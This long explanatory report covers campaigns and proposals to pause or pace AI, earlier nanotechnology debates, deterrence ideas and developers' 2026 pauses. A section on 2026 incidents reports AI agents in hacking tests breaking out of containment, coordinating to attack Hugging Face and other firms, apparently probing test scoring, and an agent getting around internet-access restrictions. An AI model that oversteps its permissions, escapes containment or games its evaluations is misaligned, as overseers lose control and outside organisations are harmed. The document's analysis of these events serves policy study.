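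The campaigners probably did not create this opinion. In August 2023, when PauseAI was a few months old, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, already found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down. In repeated surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025, after two years of protests, it was about the same, at 50 per cent.

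Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity made people more worried about that risk, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. Some critics had feared that talk of extinction would distract people from those harms. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a headline, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone will still care when they vote.

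By late 2026 PauseAI, StopAI and the signatories of the statement had not won the halt or ban they wanted. Groups that asked for less had more influence on the law. ControlAI, a London group, briefed British politicians individually, and by December 2025 more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, after objections from state officials, child-safety groups and musicians, as well as people worried about an AI catastrophe.

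That vote left California free to pass SB 53 two months later. Encode, a campaign group founded by students, was one of the bill's official sponsors. It had also sponsored a stricter bill in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and could have made them liable for catastrophes. Many technology companies opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53, which left out both provisions.

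## What can be done if the technology arrives anyway?

Campaigners and negotiators try to stop or slow a dangerous technology. People who doubt this will work can also prepare for its arrival. Their fullest debate about how to prepare was over nanotechnology, which did not yet exist.

### Drexler's plan

The American engineer Eric Drexler set out a plan in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected people to build *assemblers*, molecular machines that could put atoms in place to make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Assemblers could make goods cheap and repair human cells. But one that copied itself from ordinary matter might spread like a germ and destroy the living world, a disaster that became known as "grey goo".

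Drexler considered several ways to stop the technology and rejected them all. If some researchers refused to do the work, others would do it. If the democracies banned it, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban seemed almost impossible to verify, because replicators would be microscopic. The ban would also be hard to define. A bomb needs rare isotopes, but ordinary biochemistry leads to assemblers in small, useful steps, so negotiators would find no natural point at which to set the limit. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean fighting countries with nuclear weapons.

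Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to develop the technology first and use their lead carefully. They would keep the early replicators in sealed laboratories or in space. They would give everyone "limited assemblers" that made only approved products, so that other countries had less reason to develop their own. They might destroy the records of how they had built the first ones. Drexler expected these tactics only to gain time, which the democracies would use to build "active shields", machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria.

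Drexler admitted that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, so the danger would come before the protection. His plan for getting through that period relied on the leader staying far ahead. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, the leader could do a million years' worth of design in one year. He also thought the leader would probably use its military advantage to stop opponents from catching up. The plan therefore requires one group of governments to dominate the world for a time without abusing its power. Drexler hoped that open institutions with strong checks and balances would prevent abuse, but he did not show that anyone could build them in time.

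### Joy's reply and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the book calming at first. If nanotechnology was going to solve so many problems, he felt less need to solve them himself. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he reread the book with alarm. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. He argued that because these technologies would require knowledge more than rare materials, a small group might be able to use them for mass destruction.

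Joy thought that nobody could build shields in time, and that a shield might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on searching for some kinds of knowledge. The environmental writer Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

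Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which he called a "shining example". That example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union expanded its own programme after promising to give it up. Joy accepted that companies' laboratories would have to be inspected on an unprecedented scale, and that people would lose some privacy.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy about these technologies in 1998, agreed that they were dangerous. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would give up only the most dangerous designs. For example,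 they might build replicators that had to fetch their instructions from a central computer, so that an escaped one could not multiply.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defence could work. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers. He expected people to defend themselves even more vigorously against replicators that could kill. This overlooks that programmers improved virus defences by learning from thousands of infections, most of which did little damage. If a defence failed against a replicator that could destroy the living world, there might be no chance to learn from the failure.

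### Rules for machines that nobody built

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, drafted detailed rules. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The *Foresight Guidelines*, published that June, said that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in nature. Designers could, for instance, make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" or stop working on a set date. If replicators carried their own blueprints, these were to be encrypted so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense and the replicators could not evolve.

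The group did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. But if so few people could do decisive harm, voluntary guidelines would be no safer, since people can ignore those too.

Drexler then changed his mind about the danger. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called runaway replicators an "obsolete distraction". He argued that a desktop factory that could not copy itself would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody had a reason to do the difficult work of building anything like a runaway replicator. He worried more about what competing states and companies would deliberately make. In *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a colleague of Drexler's reported that Kurzweil suspected the institute had moved away from replicators largely for political reasons, and that he thought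 people would still need them for defence.

Nobody has built Drexler's assemblers or his desktop factory, though Joy had thought the breakthrough quite likely by about 2020. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could never work, because chemistry does not allow a machine to pick up and place atoms freely. Governments spent billions on "nanotechnology", but mostly on new materials, coatings and electronics. Lewis (2009) pointed out that the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 were making rules for experiments they could already do, while self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away and most scientists doubted it.

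The case therefore provides little evidence about which strategy works. No country led the race or built a shield, and nobody gave up a working assembler. Assemblers never appeared because they were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build. If governments had banned them in 1986, people would now cite the ban as a success, and supporters of shields could claim the same if the United States had built those instead. Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, considers Joy's picture of the dangers partly outdated but his question about relinquishment still important.

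### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Drexler wanted shields in place before dangerous replicators could spread. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues generalised this idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They define differential development as influencing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. Funders and governments can delay a risky technology or speed up three kinds of technology that reduce its risk. Safety technologies, such as the weakened bacteria that biologists used after Asilomar, make the risky technology itself less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from it. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefits in another way.

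This approach requires people to predict how technologies will interact, though it doesn't require anyone to dominate the world. It also works only if funders have enough influence over the risky technology or its rivals to change the order in which they arrive.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, to distinguish it from effective accelerationism. He wanted to speed up technologies such as ways to clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check facts, which protect people without giving anyone the power to decide who deserves protection. He worried that a single group leading the world to safety, as in Drexler's plan, would be a danger.

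In January 2025 Buterin accepted that defensive technologies might not be ready if superintelligence came soon. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that was not enough, he said, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. His strategy therefore includes something close to a moratorium.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise behind such emergency measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also reject technological determinism and think people can remain in control. They recommend building resilience, so that society can better limit and recover from harm whatever its source.

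They think many defences belong outside the model. An AI asked to write a marketing email can't tell whether the person will use it to deceive someone, but an email filter or a bank may catch the fraud. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems. Their argument is strongest for harms that grow slowly enough for people to notice and respond. It is much weaker if an AI could do enormous damage before most organisations had adopted it. But many of the measures, such as fixing hospital software, would be worth taking in either case.

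### What a germ-killing lamp can do

Far-ultraviolet lamps are a good example of a protective technology. Their light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages germs in the air but barely penetrates human skin. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five of the lamps in a room-sized chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. The lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 per cent. To achieve the same reduction without them, the ventilation would have had to replace the air another 184 times an hour.

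Suppose that each person with a new virus infects three others, two of them in public buildings and one elsewhere. If lamps prevent 90 per cent of the infections in public buildings, each person infects 0.2 people there and one elsewhere, for a total of 1.2. The outbreak still grows, but in the fifth round of infection, one initial case leads to about 2.5 new cases instead of 243, so scientists have much longer to develop a vaccine.

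The lamps work even if no one has identified the germ, so they could help against both a natural virus and an engineered one. They would also be hard to use as a weapon. But they do nothing about diseases that spread through food, water, touch or insect bites, and they may act too slowly when two people talk face to face. They would not protect crops or wildlife from a mirror bacterium. People also have to install them before an outbreak.

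Results may be much worse in real buildings than in a test chamber. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put another kind of germicidal ultraviolet lamp in the shared areas of Australian care homes. They found no clear reduction in respiratory infections in their main comparison, although a second analysis suggested a fall of about 12 per cent. Residents could still infect one another in places without lamps.

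### Can defence keep pace with attack?

Except for Joy, these writers mostly assume that defenders can keep up if they start early enough. History partly supports this. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, but only in the late 1970s, almost two centuries after Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine. Companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but more than 1.5 million people had died by then. Defence eventually succeeded against both diseases, but neither could have killed everyone in the meantime.

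Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) why more investment might first help attackers and later help defenders. Suppose a program has a fixed number of flaws. When both sides search only a little, an attacker needs only one flaw the defender has missed. When both search thoroughly, the defender finds and can repair nearly all of them. This is a good reason to give software makers early access to AI that finds flaws. Early access helps less when organisations are slow to install the repairs, and the argument doesn't apply easily to biology, because nobody can send out an update that repairs the human body's weaknesses.

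There may also be attacks that no defence can stop. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group cause a catastrophe. Whether instructions are that dangerous can depend on existing defences, such as a missile shield or immunity to a disease, but some might be almost impossible to defend against in any circumstances. Nielsen thinks an easily made replicator could be one of them, and notes that life has transformed the whole planet before, when microbes filled the air with oxygen. The only protection against such a recipe would be to prevent people from developing the science that leads to it.

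Nobody knows of such a recipe today, so Nielsen's argument doesn't show that defence will fail. But it means that differential development can't fully replace prevention. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a later talk in which Joy said that more technology cannot solve the problem of managing technology. That is too sweeping, since vaccines and safer reactors have helped, but it may still be true of a technology that allows no second chance.

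### Deterrence

A state can also protect itself by threatening to retaliate. Under *mutual assured destruction*, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the other in return, many of them in submarines, so neither could gain by striking first. A good missile defence could upset this balance by making one side think it could survive retaliation, so protective technologies are not always stabilising. Deterrence has held so far, but false alarms have come close to starting a nuclear war, and nobody knows how much of its success was luck.

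Drexler had feared that if the democracies approached a breakthrough, their rivals might attack while they still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed using that threat to hold states back. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to gaining permanent dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, and thought it already described the situation between the great powers. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and how it might escalate.

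The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state might not know when a rival's research was close to giving that rival control. It could attack too early (over a harmless project) or too late. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since its owners could rebuild in secret or underground, and a state that expected sabotage would have a reason to hurry.

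Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact red lines. Nuclear deterrence has indeed survived a good deal of ambiguity. But MAIM requires states to stop research they may see as ordinary economic development, whereas nuclear deterrence only requires them not to use weapons they already have. If governments opened their data centres to inspection so that rivals could judge the danger, they would have much of what they need for a treaty. Hendrycks himself called for a pause in 2026.

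### Does preparation weaken prevention?

People who prepare for a technology may make others less willing to stop it. Drexler openly wanted this. He called blocking research a "pseudo-solution", said campaigns to block it wasted activists' effort, and hoped enough people would argue against such campaigns. But he also wanted activists to press for selective delays, to gain time for shields.

Some people fear that geoengineering will reduce support for cutting emissions, and researchers have tested whether learning about it has this effect. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some participants in Germany about spraying particles into the stratosphere, then gave all of them a chance to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about the spraying bought more offsets than those who had not. In an American experiment, however, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that people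 who read about geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions.

These experiments suggest that how people describe their preparations matters. Describing a defence as partial and unreliable may even make the danger seem more serious. But the experiments tested members of the public, and a government or company that already wants the technology might use even a partial defence as an excuse to go ahead.

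### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy*, a post about what to do if neither prevention nor preparation was likely to work. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to make superintelligent AI safe, so people should aim to die with more dignity by improving the chance of survival, even if it remained tiny. The April Fools' Day date let readers take the post as a joke, but his arguments were serious.

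Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. He thought this would give people who expected to lose a reason to keep working carefully. It would also discourage desperate or unethical schemes, since people who no longer believe they must save the world have less excuse for them.

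Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied that month in *Don't Die With Dignity; Instead Play to Your Outs*. In card games, a player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing game. Ladish thought people would work harder and plan better by looking for ways to win than by thinking about how to die. Yudkowsky's post had warned that people who think this way may assume one lucky break, then another, and end up planning for a world they don't live in. A plan that needs three independent breaks, each with a one in five chance, will get all three less than 1 per cent of the time.

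When someone knows the starting chance of survival, both approaches rank actions in the same order, because whatever raises the chance most also raises the odds most. They can differ when the starting chance is uncertain. Counting dignity gives as much credit for doubling the odds in a nearly hopeless situation as in an evenly balanced one. But doubling the odds raises the chance of survival much more in the balanced case, so someone trying to maximise that chance would put more effort there, and Ladish's advice serves that aim better.

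Other critics disputed the premise. The safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed in June 2022 that AI might well cause a catastrophe, but thought Yudkowsky was much too confident that it would. If people who could help prevent a catastrophe accept the prediction and give up, it becomes a little more likely to come true. Yudkowsky did not want them to give up, and MIRI later began campaigning for an international halt.

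## Why have AI developers and their critics turned towards slowing down?

MIRI now campaigns against building machines more intelligent than people, but its founders meant to build one as soon as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers set it up in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky, who was about 20, thought that such a machine would work out what was right and do it. He also feared that people would destroy themselves if they got nanotechnology before AI.

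Within a few years he had changed his mind about the machine. He now thought that greater intelligence would make it better at reaching its goals, but that the goals would be good only if its designers knew how to choose them and build them in. The institute worked on that problem for most of the next two decades and took its present name in 2013. In late 2020 its leaders announced that the research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

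In March 2023, a year after his "dignity" post, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It released its draft treaty in 2025, soon after Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

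MIRI moved from trying to accelerate AI to preparing for it, and then to advocating a halt, changing course each time it lost confidence in its strategy. Its leaders did not think a halt was likely when they began asking for one, but they had come to think that safety researchers were even less likely to finish their work in time.

### The letter that no leading developer obeyed

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same month. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

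In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the signatories wanted, but Altman gave no sign that they had influenced him, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is reasonable for laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time for lawmakers and auditors, who had barely started. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI when Amodei wrote in September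 2026.

### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Amodei had been much less willing to slow down at the start of 2026. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it almost as fast and authoritarian countries would carry on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was committing himself to the race by saying "that others will go ahead regardless".

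The following month Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had been founded partly to show that caution could spread, but it was now making the replacement argument. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

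Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time that Anthropic seemed to be going into "triage mode" because ways of measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that danger could now increase gradually without setting off an alarm. The 2023 promise was useful mainly for when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached, although the company could reply that a promise it no longer expected to keep would have protected nobody.

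By June Amodei was asking for more from governments. He wrote that transparency laws and export controls had "felt like all that was possible" but were "not enough". He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software, had made the danger undeniable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic also offered that month to slow down if every rival did, and dismisses the offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep. In the terms of the assurance game, though, the offer was better than saying that nobody can stop.

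### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

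Other companies then made similar admissions. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that its model had broken into another company. In September, after a newspaper asked, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

Most of these models had been told to hack something as part of a test, and Meta's got onto the internet because of a mistake in the test's setup. So the incidents are better evidence that developers could not keep their agents inside a test than that the agents had formed hostile plans. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents behaving the same way might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess, but what the agents had already done was a *warning event*, an incident that makes a danger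 visible and changes what is politically possible, as the fallout on the *Lucky Dragon* had done for nuclear testing.

### What the employees asked for

Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They said the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wanted the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier."

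They asked for the ability to slow down, but did not yet ask anybody to do so. The request resembles MIRI's proposed "off switch" in this respect, and was much easier for employers to accept than the 2023 letter. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company.

Several signatories described a collective action problem in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game, where each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. But most signatories could not commit their companies, and Sutskever warned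 that a badly designed system could make things worse.

### The companies begin to pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

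Amodei published his September essay between the two pauses. He wanted to slow down partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also now knew how he would use the time. He wrote that current models were an "almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers, so an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

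Amodei and MIRI therefore want more time for different reasons. MIRI lost hope in its research, whereas Amodei thinks that safety research has only recently become productive. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

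Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators matter to the other steps because a company is unlikely to keep to a limit for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to it too.

### Two statements on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that the company had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its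 progress on safety by January.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and the company had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

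Most of the essay is about a proposed federal law for frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, submit to testing, and let evaluators work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei left the thresholds to an agency and suggested no values. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

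A few hours later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI designed to follow human intentions might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with its ability to monitor what a model is doing. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

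OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, among other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 does about as well as one that has narrowed the possibilities to eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. One advantage is that developers calculate perplexity anyway. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate it in different ways. It is also an odd way to compare AI with people, because even small language models were better than people at predicting the next piece of a text by 2022. And a model's skill at acting in the world depends on later training as well as on how well it predicts text.

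Altman told Musk in 2015 that people almost certainly could not stop AI. He and Brockman have now written that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they asked every other leading developer to say the same. That is a considerable change in what he would call possible. But the statement sets no threshold, date or penalty. The Canadian education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

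### What outsiders could check

| Step | What the company has done | Public evidence from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Begun working with them | Evaluators are at work; one critic says that they lack full access |
| Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more | Postponed pretraining, by its own account | None for the original date or the new one |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted it as an experiment | No published check |
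| OpenAI's September pause | Paused training and testing, by its own account | No published check of its extent |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposed them and promised to publish its perplexity results | Nothing to check until there are thresholds |

The most useful outside evidence concerns Anthropic's pace of development. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of the increase probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate supports Amodei's main reason for slowing down, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

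Embedded evaluators may be getting less access than Amodei promised. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they don't have all the access an employee would, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see which experiments are running could not confirm that a company is observing the 14-day wait. It will also be hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, and for now Anthropic decides which is which.

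There is better evidence for the delay than for the wait. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the legal document for its share offering, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model from theft. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

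### Are the developers protecting themselves?

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which in this case means using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. The charge has some merit, because a company that had just raised $81 billion from investors can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a three-month wait much more easily than a new laboratory trying to catch up.

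Critics gained more evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, possibly including parts of the Californian law that Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic official soon said that the company would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay takes the opposite position. The company's next draft should show whether it listened to its critics or is saying different things in public and in private.

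According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while people are arguing about AI rules in public and already distrust the industry. That makes the November proposals easier to defend than the leaked bill, which few people were supposed to see. Amodei's rules would also bind Anthropic, and he writes in the essay that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

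Some critics suspect that Anthropic was motivated by its share price. The company went public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he published it. But a widely used share index added the company that same day, so many funds had to buy the stock regardless of the essay. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had kept releasing products, including a new Claude model ten days after the September essay. The timing is a good reason to want outside checks, but it isn't evidence of whether slower development would make AI safer.

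### How much time would these measures gain?

Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
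|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime. Amodei told Anthropic's staff to continue their smaller experiments and their work on improving existing models, and he accepts that smaller-scale research will recover part of the lost time. He still calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a six-week delay may put a company behind its competitors without doing much to slow the industry as a whole.

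Lifland's figures are medians from a forecasting model of events that have never happened, and he stresses how uncertain they are. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. They suggest that a rule about how companies use new AI models would have a much larger effect than a late start on one model.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, while the government tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. thezvi asks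 Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's essay leaves this unclear, because he gives China as one reason against a pause and the benefits of AI as another.

### Would China overtake?

The main argument against slowing down is about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a version he often hears, in which America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. This is the rivalry claim applied to a whole country. The conclusion assumes that any slowdown would end the United States' lead and that nothing could persuade China to change course.

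ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, examined the first assumption in December. It accepted Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies were about seven months behind, but estimated that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American work.

The estimate starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk suggests that they gain a little more in other ways, such as buying training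 data after the price has fallen.

If this is right, American companies could slow down without losing their whole lead, because the Chinese companies following them would slow down too. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for six months longer, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

Limits on computing power would also shorten the American lead by less than one might expect. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If that relationship held, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power for research would lose about three months of the lead rather than half of it.

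The estimate has several weaknesses. There is little evidence about how much distillation helps, and the Institute for Progress relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek had published. Epoch measured its seven months from public releases, which probably understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this. The gap also seems smallest in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Distillation works well there because anyone can run the code and see whether it is correct.

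We also don't know how Chinese companies would behave if the leader slowed down. They might put more effort into their own research. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly argue that the important question is how large the gap would be during a slowdown, not how large it is today.

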